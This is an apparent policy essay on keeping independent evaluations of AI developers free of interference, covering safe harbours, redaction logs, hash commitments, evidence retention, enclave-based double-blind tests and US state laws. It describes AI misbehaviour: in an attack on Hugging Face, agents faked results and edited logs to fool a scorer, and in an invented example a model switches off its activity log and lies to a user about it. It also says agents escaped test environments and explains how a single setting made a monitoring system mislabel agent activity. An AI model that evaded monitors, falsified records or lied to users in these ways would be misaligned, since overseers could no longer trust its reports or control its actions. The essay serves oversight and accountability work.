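Evaluators do things that could otherwise get them sued, such as trying to break into the company's monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues propose a contractual safe harbour, in which the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Organisations already make similar promises to security researchers who look for flaws in their software. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, from both lawmakers and developers, provided evaluators follow established good practice and nobody escapes liability for real harm.

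A safe harbour that covers only the agreed scope discourages an evaluator from following a surprising lead beyond it, and the Hugging Face investigation shows how much can lie outside the agreed dates. Charnock and colleagues would pair the safe harbour with a procedure for widening access during the work. The company would grant a request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give the evaluator.

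Another risk is that a plaintiff might demand an evaluator's notes in court, as Capital One's customers demanded the Mandiant report. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator warn the company of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. This is reasonable, but it means an independent evaluator would help keep the company's information from the public.

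Employees can also face retaliation. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what the company called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was close to signing contracts with outside assessors.

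When a company dismisses an employee for sharing too much with an evaluator, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but the employee may have had a good reason to break a real rule. Either way, if other employees believe that talking to evaluators is dangerous, they will say less, and the evaluators' report will contain less information even if nobody edits it.

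Clear written permission for employees to speak with evaluators would help more than a general promise not to retaliate. Anthropic gave a version of this permission when it encouraged staff to treat the METR team as colleagues. A contract could go further and state that an employee does not breach confidentiality by answering an evaluator's question in a private interview, even if the answer is out of scope. The company would still be protected because the evaluator has also signed a confidentiality agreement.

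Charnock and colleagues also propose protecting individual evaluators who go to the authorities from retaliation by their own organisation as well as by the developer. An organisation that depends on a company's goodwill could pressure a staff member who wants to report something serious.

### Can a company refuse access next time?

On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing by a top British AI safety institute, evidently the AI Security Institute. Semafor gave no reason, and Anthropic does not seem to have published one. The news raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review advanced AI. On the same day, Anthropic promised METR wide-ranging access to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

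Anthropic's refusal shows that even a company with an unusually good record on access can say no to a government institute without explaining itself. It doesn't show that Anthropic feared the result, since the company was inviting in a demanding evaluator that same day. There may have been an innocent explanation, such as a launch date that left no time for weeks of testing. Still, a developer that can choose its evaluators can influence what gets reported without editing the reports. Charnock and colleagues make the related point that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results.

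The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, described how its members carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the members to decide when to do so.

A long contract protects an evaluator from pressure to soften its findings, but less so as the contract nears its end. If an evaluator with a twelve-month contract publishes a damning report in the third month, the company must still give it access for nine more months. If it publishes the same findings in the eleventh month, the company can decline to renew a few weeks later. Automatic renewal, with a public explanation if either side stops, would make this protection more even. So would an agreement to publish the final report only after the parties have decided on renewal.

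Evaluators have some leverage. A company that has publicly promised embedded evaluators would be embarrassed to have none. Evaluators are also useful to the companies they evaluate. Charnock and colleagues write that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could make the system mislabel an agent's activity, making monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. METR also found a flaw that had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later. A sensible company would want more of this testing, but it could get that without a public report.

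### Will evaluators carry secrets to rivals?

This worry is stronger for embedded evaluators than for outsiders who test a model over the internet. Embedded evaluators overhear conversations, see systems outside their scope, and learn how a company's engineers approach difficult training problems. An exit search wouldn't find this kind of knowledge, and agreements that forbid copying documents don't cover it.

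Charnock and colleagues answer that employees have the same knowledge and may be able to move straight to a competitor, so an evaluator with a one-year cooling-off period could be a smaller risk than an employee. This seems right for individuals but is less convincing for organisations, because an employee works for one lab at a time, while an evaluation organisation may have teams in several.

Both remedies that companies raised in the October talks would reduce evaluators' independence. If a company employee watches the evaluators at work, staff may not speak freely, which would defeat the purpose of METR's request for private interviews. The company could instead protect its documents by logging the evaluators' use of its computers and checking what leaves the building, without having an employee in the room.

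Barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once could do more damage if the rule covers whole organisations rather than individuals. An organisation confined to one developer would depend on that developer completely. It would also be unable to compare companies, which is how an outsider learns whether a safeguard is weaker than normal. Separate teams with no access to each other's work, as Anthropic has arranged with METR, solve most of the problem with fewer drawbacks. They let the organisation keep several clients while preventing any one person from carrying one lab's methods into another.

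### Do strict terms mean no access?

While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid independence terms by declining to be assessed. Charnock and colleagues worry that publication exposes developers who volunteer to embarrassment and lawsuits while sparing those that don't, so strict terms might drive away the well-intentioned companies first. This is the best argument for accepting approval rights and exit clauses at the start, since an evaluator with access under a poor contract may prevent an accident that an evaluator without access could not.

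Events in October are some evidence against this. On 5 October Anthropic reportedly wanted strict editorial control, and ten days later it announced terms for METR without a veto. The letter with 200 signatures, the accord and a Reuters report contrasting the company's private position with its chief executive's essay all appeared between those dates or shortly before them. Evaluators who held out got better terms and kept their access. But Anthropic had made an unusually specific public promise, and METR is the evaluator with the strongest reputation. A lesser-known organisation dealing with a company that had promised nothing might have lost the work to a more accommodating firm.

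Bad terms also harm the public. Charnock and colleagues warn that even a bare announcement that a review took place can create a false sense of security, and a friendly report that the company had the right to approve is even more reassuring. The limits of current testing make this worse. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and a co-author of *Embedded Assessments*, said that evaluating systems of many interacting agents is "a mess". If a careful, independent evaluation supports only modest confidence, one whose text the company influenced supports less, and most readers won't adjust for that.

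An evaluator could reasonably let a company approve its report on a short pilot meant to find and fix faults, as long as the evaluator publishes the terms and nobody presents the pilot as public assurance. It should be much less willing to do this for a report on whether a model is safe to release. The pilot's terms also need an end date, or the company will have little reason to improve them.

Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US law require embedded evaluators. This would stop a developer from refusing evaluators altogether, but it could still reject individual ones it didn't like unless the law also set rules for who appoints them.

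## Which records and disclosures would reveal interference with a report?

A contract can forbid a company from softening an evaluator's conclusions, but readers can't tell whether the company complied unless somebody kept a record. Most of the useful records are easy to keep and don't require anyone to publish secrets. Some have to exist before testing starts, because few people will trust a record that appears only after a dispute.

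### Terms and plans

The simplest record is the contract. If an evaluator publishes its terms of engagement, readers can see which questions it could ask, what it could examine, and what the company could redact or block. The evaluator usually needs the company's permission to publish them. Wijk and colleagues agreed on this with OpenAI before they began the Hugging Face investigation, so readers know that OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope.

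Published terms show whether the scope was narrow or the company had a veto, but not how the company used its powers. A company may never use its veto, and an evaluator may make most of the changes a company requests even if the company has no veto. METR's informal understandings with OpenAI and Anthropic were not contract terms, and readers know about them only because METR mentioned them. Evaluators should also publish the definition of "confidential information" word for word, because a summary could hide how much the company can redact.

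If the evaluator files a testing plan in a public register like the one for medical trials before testing starts, anyone can later compare the plan with the report and ask about missing tests. The plan lists the measures, the data, the model's settings, the number of trials and what will count as a failure.

A record of every test, including unpublished ones, would reveal selective publication, which can distort results without any editing of the report. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a developer that privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and then published the top scorer. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) identifies the developer as Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models.

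The same trick would work with a safety test. Suppose the company tests 27 versions of the invented model, each of which tends to switch off its activity log in 14 of 200 trials, a rate of 7%. Chance alone will typically move each count three or four above or below 14, and the lowest of the 27 will be about 7 on average. The company can then publish "7 of 200", a true result that is half the real rate. Readers who could see 27 registered tests would know to discount it.

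Registration fails if the company tests privately first and registers only the version that did well. It also fails if the plan is vague, because almost any report would fit a plan to "assess deception". An evaluator may also have good reasons to depart from a plan. Before the Hugging Face investigation, for example, nobody knew the agents had faked transcripts, so nobody would have registered a search for them. A register should accept dated amendments, so that readers can see when and why the evaluator changed the plan.

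### A log of requested changes

Readers need a log to find out what a company did to a report, because the terms only cover what it may do. In the log, the author records every change the company requests, the requester's job, the reason, and the author's response. The author keeps the log and the company gets a copy, so that either can object to a missing or inaccurate entry.

Some of this disclosure already happens. Sato listed the kinds of material that METR had removed from its GPT-5 report, though not who had asked for each removal or why. OpenAI gave a fuller account when METR reviewed its plans for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. According to METR (2025), OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI also published the number it had adopted, 9 of 17, in the document that accompanied the model. An evaluator can account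 for its responses to a developer's requests in the same way.

The log below is invented, as are the company, evaluator and model in it. The evaluator has drafted a report on a model that switches off its own activity log, and the company has asked for four changes to the draft.

| | Who asked | Requested change | Reason given | Author's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security engineer | Replace the program name "Nightjar" with "a logging program" | An attacker could look up its weaknesses | Accepted |
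| 2 | Research manager | Change "14 of 200 trials" to "11 of 200 trials" | The log crashed by itself in three trials | Accepted after checking the crash records |
| 3 | Lawyer | Change "told the user that the log was still running" to "gave an outdated status message" | The original suggests that the model lied | Refused, because the model's chain of thought shows that it knew |
| 4 | Communications manager | Move the two false statements to the user from the summary to page 40 | The summary is too long | Accepted |

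The company may not want to publish this table because the first entry contains the name it wants to hide and the third refers to the model's private reasoning. So the evaluator publishes a version that masks the wording but keeps the job, the kind of change, the place in the report and the response.

| | Who asked | Kind of change | Place | Reason | Author's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security engineer | Remove the name of an internal program | Page 12 | Security | Accepted |
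| 2 | Research manager | Correct a number in a main finding | Summary, page 12 | Factual error | Accepted after checking records |
| 3 | Lawyer | Reword a main finding | Summary | Masked | Refused |
| 4 | Communications manager | Move a main finding out of the summary | Summary to page 40 | Length | Accepted |

A reader can learn a lot from the masked version. The only secret removed was a program's name, and a security engineer asked for that, as one would expect. The author checked a number before changing it, and a lawyer tried to reword a main finding but failed. The fourth entry is the worrying one, because a communications manager persuaded the author to move a main finding to page 40. The reader can turn to that page, find the two false statements, and decide whether the summary should have mentioned them.

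A reader can't tell from the masked log whether the reasons were sincere, since the summary may really have been too long. But a reader with logs from ten reports could look for patterns, such as "security" requests that come mostly from a company's communications staff. Listing employees' jobs instead of their names would protect them from personal criticism and still allow this comparison.

The company should be able to mask only the sensitive words, because if it could also mask the jobs or the places, it could blank out the fourth entry and leave the other three. ISED recommends a similar compromise for dangerous test questions, where evaluators withhold the questions but describe how they built and checked the set, perhaps with made-up examples.

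A log of requested changes includes only those that somebody writes down. A manager who knows that readers will see a request may phone instead or have an engineer make the request. The log also misses anything the author left out to avoid an argument, which METR has admitted doing with some unflattering claims. And a company could bury one important request among 300 about punctuation, so the author should list the changes that affect main findings first.

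### Saved drafts and hash commitments

Saved drafts can reveal changes missing from the log. The author can keep every version sent to the company, and an arbiter both sides trust, such as a retired judge, can compare the first draft with the published report. Each difference should match a log entry or a revision the author can explain. If the log for the invented report lists four changes and the arbiter finds a fifth, someone has to explain it.

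The comparison is only informative if the arbiter picks the right drafts. The Hugging Face investigators received most of their transcripts on the third visit and substantially rewrote their report afterwards, so comparing their first draft with the published report would mostly show the effect of new data. Comparing the 19 August version with the published one would be much more useful, because the investigators had no new data after that date but received two more rounds of feedback, redactions and final edits from OpenAI before publication on the 26th. An arbiter could probably use this comparison to find most of the changes to emphasis and tone that the investigators mentioned but did not describe.

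Drafts contain secrets, so the author can't post them online. But if they stay in a private folder, the company can later claim that the author altered them. A hash commitment lets the author fix the exact text of a draft on a particular day without revealing any of it.

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

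The evaluator uses it as follows:

1. On the day it submits the draft D, it picks a long random number r and joins it to the front of the draft.
2. It calculates C = H(r + D), where H is the hash function and + means "joined to".
3. It publishes C somewhere with a reliable date and keeps r and D secret.
4. If a dispute arises, it gives r and D to the arbiter, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches C, the arbiter has the same text that the evaluator held on that day.

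The random number r keeps outsiders from working out the document's contents by guessing. Suppose the document is a standard form, and an outsider knows everything on it except how many of the 200 trials the model misbehaved in. There are 201 possible forms, so without r the outsider could quickly calculate the string for each one and see which matched C. With r, the outsider would also have to guess a random number with perhaps 77 digits.

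A match shows that the text existed in exactly this form by the date of publication. It doesn't show who wrote the text or whether the company received it, so the company should acknowledge each string when it receives the draft. An evaluator could also commit to a harsh draft and a mild one on the same day, then reveal whichever suited it later, and a match wouldn't reveal this. Numbering the commitments and publishing all of them would make that harder, because the arbiter could ask to see every draft on the list.

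A commitment also can't prove that a draft was complete, because it is calculated from whatever file the evaluator supplies. If the evaluator deleted a chapter beforehand, perhaps after a call from a manager at the company, the shorter draft would still match its commitment, and the arbiter couldn't tell from the match that a chapter was missing. A registered plan might reveal the gap by listing a test that the draft doesn't mention. Otherwise, the arbiter would need an earlier commitment or a witness.

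The evaluator has to keep the original file as well as r, because opening and saving the file again can change hidden information in it, and then the strings won't match. The terms of engagement must also let the evaluator give the draft to the arbiter, or the commitment will be useless. A company would have little reason to refuse to let the string be published, since its 64 characters reveal nothing about the company's models.

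### Who should hold the unredacted copy?

Someone who can read both the full and public versions of a report can judge whether the redactions changed its message. METR did this with Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR could do so only because Anthropic had invited it to. If every unredacted report automatically went to an outside party, the check would not depend on an invitation.

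ISED distinguishes three audiences for evaluation results: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and developers, who may need the full details to fix a fault. The trusted bodies should hold an unredacted copy, though none of the candidates for that role is ideal.

A company's board can dismiss an executive who suppressed a finding, and it can read everything without a new confidentiality agreement. But its members are responsible for the company's interests, so they may agree to keep an embarrassing passage from the public. Anthropic already sends its risk reports to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and lets at least 200 employees read the final text. Those employees might notice an unjustified redaction, but their confidentiality duties would make it hard to tell anyone outside the company.

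A regulator is further from the company and may have legal powers to ask questions. It also has political superiors, as the US government's unpublished test of AI systems suggests. Companies would also worry about leaks from a government office, especially if several countries wanted copies.

The third option is an organisation with no other business with the developer, such as a university or an audit body. It would need money and staff who understand the reports, and the developer should not be able to choose or replace it alone.

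Whoever holds the full copy should have a duty to read it. An unread copy may deter a few people from tampering, because somebody could later compare the versions, but it won't help current readers. The holder could have 30 days to compare the full and published versions and publish a short opinion on whether the redactions change the conclusions. This would resemble METR's redaction summary statement, except that the holder would not need the company's permission to test its next model. The holder would still miss anything that never reached the full version, including a test that lawyers had advised against.

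### Corrections after publication

Companies often revise reports after publishing them, sometimes for good reasons. A public changelog lists those revisions, so readers know where to look for interference, but they have to rely on the company to record them honestly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company gave it only to selected partners, came out on 7 April. The next day Anthropic added a changelog with four items:

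- It corrected two typing errors in model names.
- It removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.
- It changed some naming so that readers would not confuse the company's own version of a capability index with the public one.
- It corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the Eleos report.

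The last item matters most here because it shows that a developer's account of an outsider's findings was out of date when the system card was published. The changelog names the two affected sections, so a reader can find the corrected text, but it omits the old wording, who noticed the problem, and whether the correction made the findings sound better or worse for Anthropic. Someone who downloaded the document on 7 April can compare the two files to see the direction of the change. Other readers would have to find an archived copy.

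Anthropic could have answered these questions in another sentence or two by giving the old text, the new text and who requested the change. The correction was probably innocent, since outside evaluators keep revising their own reports. The company deserves credit for flagging it within a day.

A changelog shows only the edits that the company chooses to list, so the company could replace a file without recording the change. Publishing the hash of every version would discourage this, because anyone who had kept a copy could check whether its hash was listed. Neither measure reveals changes made before the first publication, when lawyers and communications staff do most of their reviewing.

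### Results before and after safeguards

A company can also mislead readers by choosing which version of the model to describe. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The version customers use refuses many of them, and separate filters may block more. A test of the public version therefore measures what a customer can get the model to do, which may be less than what a test of the helpful-only version would show it is able to do.

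Suppose two models each give useful answers to 2% of questions about making a nerve agent when their safeguards are on. With the safeguards off, the first model answers 3% and the second answers 70%. If both companies publish only the 2%, readers can't tell that the first model has almost no knowledge of nerve agents, while the second would be very dangerous if someone stole its weights or bypassed its safeguards. Publishing only the 70% would also mislead readers, because ordinary customers can't get those answers.

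Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish safety results for each model both with and without its safeguards. They reviewed leading developers' disclosures in March 2025 and found that companies rarely tested both versions, used no standard methods, and often described the results too vaguely to help policymakers. They also want companies to disclose the capabilities of both versions to approved government bodies. Bucknall and colleagues add that an evaluator with access to both versions can measure the safeguards' effect directly. In the invented example, the safeguards reduce the rate of dangerous answers by 68 percentage points in one model and by one point in the other.

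If every report had to include results from both the final model with safeguards and the helpful-only version, a lawyer who removed one would leave an obvious gap. Anthropic states in the Mythos Preview system card that results come from the final model with safeguards unless otherwise noted, and that some tests for catastrophic risk used the helpful-only version. Readers can therefore tell which version each test used, but not always what result the other would have produced.

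Reporting both numbers doesn't guarantee good testing. If the testers don't try hard to get dangerous answers out of the helpful-only version, the "before" figure will be low even if the model can give such answers. A company could also test a weaker model than the one it sells, and readers might not notice unless an identifying code shows which version it tested.

### Keeping the evidence

Saved drafts won't help much if the evidence behind them no longer exists. An arbiter who finds that a company changed a count of 14 trials to 11 will want to check the records of all 200 trials. If the company has deleted them, the arbiter can only compare one person's word with another's.

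*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers should keep and give to investigators on request: logs of what the agent did, documents about the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. It argues that existing incident databases are little help because contributions are voluntary and usually omit sensitive evidence such as the chain of thought.

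Investigators need each of these records to answer a different question about the cause. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, began bringing up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An investigator without the old and new prompts could only have guessed at the cause. A month earlier, an update had made an OpenAI model too flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial. Nobody could check that explanation without records of each change.

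Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine such training records routinely. According to MINT Research, Apollo expects some bad behaviour to appear partway through training and disappear from view before the final version. If so, a company that keeps only the finished model keeps the version in which testers are least likely to see the behaviour. Apollo therefore asks for intermediate versions and a record of each change during training, including what staff had seen and what they did about it.

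Companies need to keep records for longer than they may expect. Anthropic was able to discover in August that one of its models had attacked a real system in January only because it still had the January transcripts. A rule that deleted transcripts after six months would have erased the only evidence. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Investigators may want to revisit any of these incidents, and METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, so companies would need to keep those models too. OpenAI says it encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, which could allow future experiments if it also keeps the key.

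Small omissions can waste a lot of an investigator's time. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied after that attack showed when each agent had started and stopped but not when it had taken each action, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power it had. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. They checked 20 estimates against exact times from OpenAI and found them accurate to within seconds or a few minutes. But in a separate check, their worst estimate was about nine hours off, which could reverse the apparent order of two important events in an attack that developed over a few days.

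### Protecting logs from staff and from agents

Some deletion is legitimate because privacy law may require a company to erase a customer's conversation. Meta gave a similar reason when former researchers accused it of destroying evidence about children. A company can avoid such arguments by recording the date, legal basis and approver of each deletion, and by suspending routine deletion as soon as an investigation seems possible. Employees under investigation should not have permission to erase the logs.

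AI agents may also try to change the evidence. In the Hugging Face attack, agents believed that a scoring system would read their transcripts, so they had a reason to make them look innocent. They commonly edited log files on the machines where they worked, but this didn't affect the investigators' evidence because OpenAI had collected the transcripts through a separate mechanism that the agents didn't control. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent managed to rewrite an earlier part of a transcript.

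The separate mechanism recorded the results that the agents' machines sent back, so when agents learned to fake a result, the fake went into the protected transcript. The successful fakes that the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but a safely stored log can still contain false results. An investigator would also want to compare the transcript with something the agent can't influence, such as the network's record of traffic.

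The other weakness was that OpenAI didn't collect the agents' messages to one another until 20 July. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored those messages, so they could probably have deleted some. The investigators thought deletion unlikely because they had seen no successful attempt and the agents had little reason to try, but they couldn't rule it out. Hourly copies stored elsewhere would have settled the question.

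A company can make tampering with a log easier to detect by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If somebody deletes entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches the entry before it, and an investigator can find the break. A person or agent with full control of the system could hide the break by recalculating all the later hashes. The company can expose this by sending the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour, because the recalculated hashes would not match the ones already sent.

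Hourly hashing protects only the log entries made before the latest hash. Someone could still tamper with newer entries, and no later check can restore an event that nobody recorded or correct an entry that was false from the start.

### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

So far, the evaluator has learned the company's secrets, and the company has needed a way to keep them out of the report. A test can instead be designed so that the evaluator never learns them, which leaves the company with less to redact.

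Running a test through a developer's ordinary interface shows the developer the evaluator's questions, and the developer might later train on them by accident or on purpose. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over the model's weights. These are the numbers that make up the trained model, and they are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed them over to protect an outsider's test.

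In the summer of 2026, Google and AVERI, a nonprofit AI auditing research institute headed by Miles Brundage, tried to get around the problem by running the test inside a secure enclave. This is a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so neither the computer's owner nor the cloud company running it can read the contents. The chips also produce a signed hash of the software inside, which lets both sides check remotely that the enclave is running the program they agreed to.

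In the planned procedure, one side starts the enclave, which lets that side switch the enclave off but grants no other privilege. Both sides check the signed hash. The developer then uploads its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions, along with any code they need. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve, and it releases the results to whichever side they chose beforehand.

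Each side can also hide parts of its code from the other. Software made by the nonprofit OpenMined checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator therefore has good reason to believe that the other side's hidden code can't leak its questions. Readers of a redacted safety report have no comparable assurance about the redacted text.

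The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had seen them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so it couldn't dispute individual answers before AVERI graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. An earlier trial, in 2024, used an old public model and only five questions.

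Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, state without qualification in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Trask and colleagues, who include all three, are more careful. Some of Google's own code was too hard to replace with open software, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Enclaves protect users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them, but in this test the cloud company was also the developer being evaluated.

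The evaluator also cannot directly check whether the hidden weights belong to the model customers use. It could send the same harmless questions to the test model and the customer model and compare the answers. The developer could also publish a hash of the weights before the test.

The method suits question-and-answer tests. It would not have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, where the investigators needed to read transcripts and talk to staff, or with METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, where the evidence was itself secret. The method adds less than 5% to the computing required, by Trask and colleagues' account, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work.

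Google and AVERI published the method without a safety score for Gemini. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work and gave Google a confidential report, partly descriptive and partly based on a small number of measurements. Google may have had no say in leaving out the score, because the trial was meant to test the method and a score from a small trial might have misled people. A registered plan could have shown whether the two organisations decided to keep the score private before or after AVERI graded the answers.

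## What does the law say about redaction, record keeping and independent audits?

Companies can choose whether to keep most of the records that would expose interference with a report. California has required companies to keep a few of these records since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

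The laws cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. A lawyer who cut a finding about teenagers' mental health from a system card would probably not violate these laws.

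### Redaction in California

Under section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A system card is enough if it contains the required information. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to use outside evaluators, so a developer whose own staff did all the testing can comply by disclosing that.

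California lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. This list is exhaustive and doesn't include avoiding embarrassment or lawsuits, whereas Anthropic describes its own list as not exhaustive. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years, but it doesn't have to send that information to anyone.

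Trade secrecy is the broadest of these grounds. US law generally protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report on research speed would probably qualify. A company might even argue that an alarming test result qualifies, because rivals could use it to win customers. No public enforcement case seems to have tested this argument. Martinez (2025) cites a law firm's warning that the disclosure rules create a conflict between open governance and trade-secret law, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were struggling with how to protect their secrets.

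SB 53 limits redaction only in documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and an outside evaluator's report is not one of them. The law therefore doesn't prevent a contract like OpenAI's with METR, which gave OpenAI a right to block conclusions about risk.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban extends beyond formal reports, so a press release could violate it. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers pay them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

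### What New York left out

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Section 1421 has the same grounds for redaction, five-year retention rule and ban on misleading statements as SB 53 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Section 1427 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

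Legislators dropped some stricter requirements from New York's RAISE Act. The bill as introduced would have made large developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version in the New York State Senate would also have made developers keep an unredacted safety protocol, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions". These records would have shown investigators when a company weakened a commitment, though they would not have covered test reports. Under the final act, a large developer must publish and justify any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, but the developer makes the first judgement about which changes are material.

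New York could still add record-keeping duties without passing another law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and section 1429 lets that office consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could, for example, require developers to log the changes their lawyers request.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act has the same redaction and retention rules as the other two states' laws. It is also the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days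 after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later.

Section 10(d) bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods and information they used. The lead auditor must sign it.

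These rules prevent the most obvious kinds of dependence, but the developer still chooses the auditor. It can hire a different one the next year without explaining why, which a listed company can't do with its financial auditor. The act requires no waiting period before an auditor takes a job at the developer. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm has one if it earns money by selling the developer's models to clients.

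Under the Illinois law, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Because the audit covers all of section 10, which includes the redaction rules, the auditor must report any material redaction made without a permitted ground. Auditors will have a legal right to compare the public and unredacted versions, whereas METR needed Anthropic's invitation to do so.

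The developer regains some control when the auditor delivers the report. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy that it redacts itself. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may still withhold the redacted parts if they ask to see the report. Brundage and colleagues propose instead sending unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

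The act gives the auditor no right to publish its own version or dispute the redactions in public, and the developer may impose confidentiality requirements. The next year's auditor could object, because publishing the report properly is one of the duties it audits, but the developer hires that auditor too. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Failing to have an audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

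### Employees who report a problem

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, forbids a frontier developer to stop certain employees from reporting dangers or to retaliate against them for doing so. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills someone. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

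If a lawyer's edit made a system card misleading, a tester who saw this could therefore report it to the attorney general, regardless of the tester's confidentiality agreement. This probably wouldn't apply to an edit that softened a verb but left the card accurate. If the company dismissed the tester, the tester would have to show that reporting the edit contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway.

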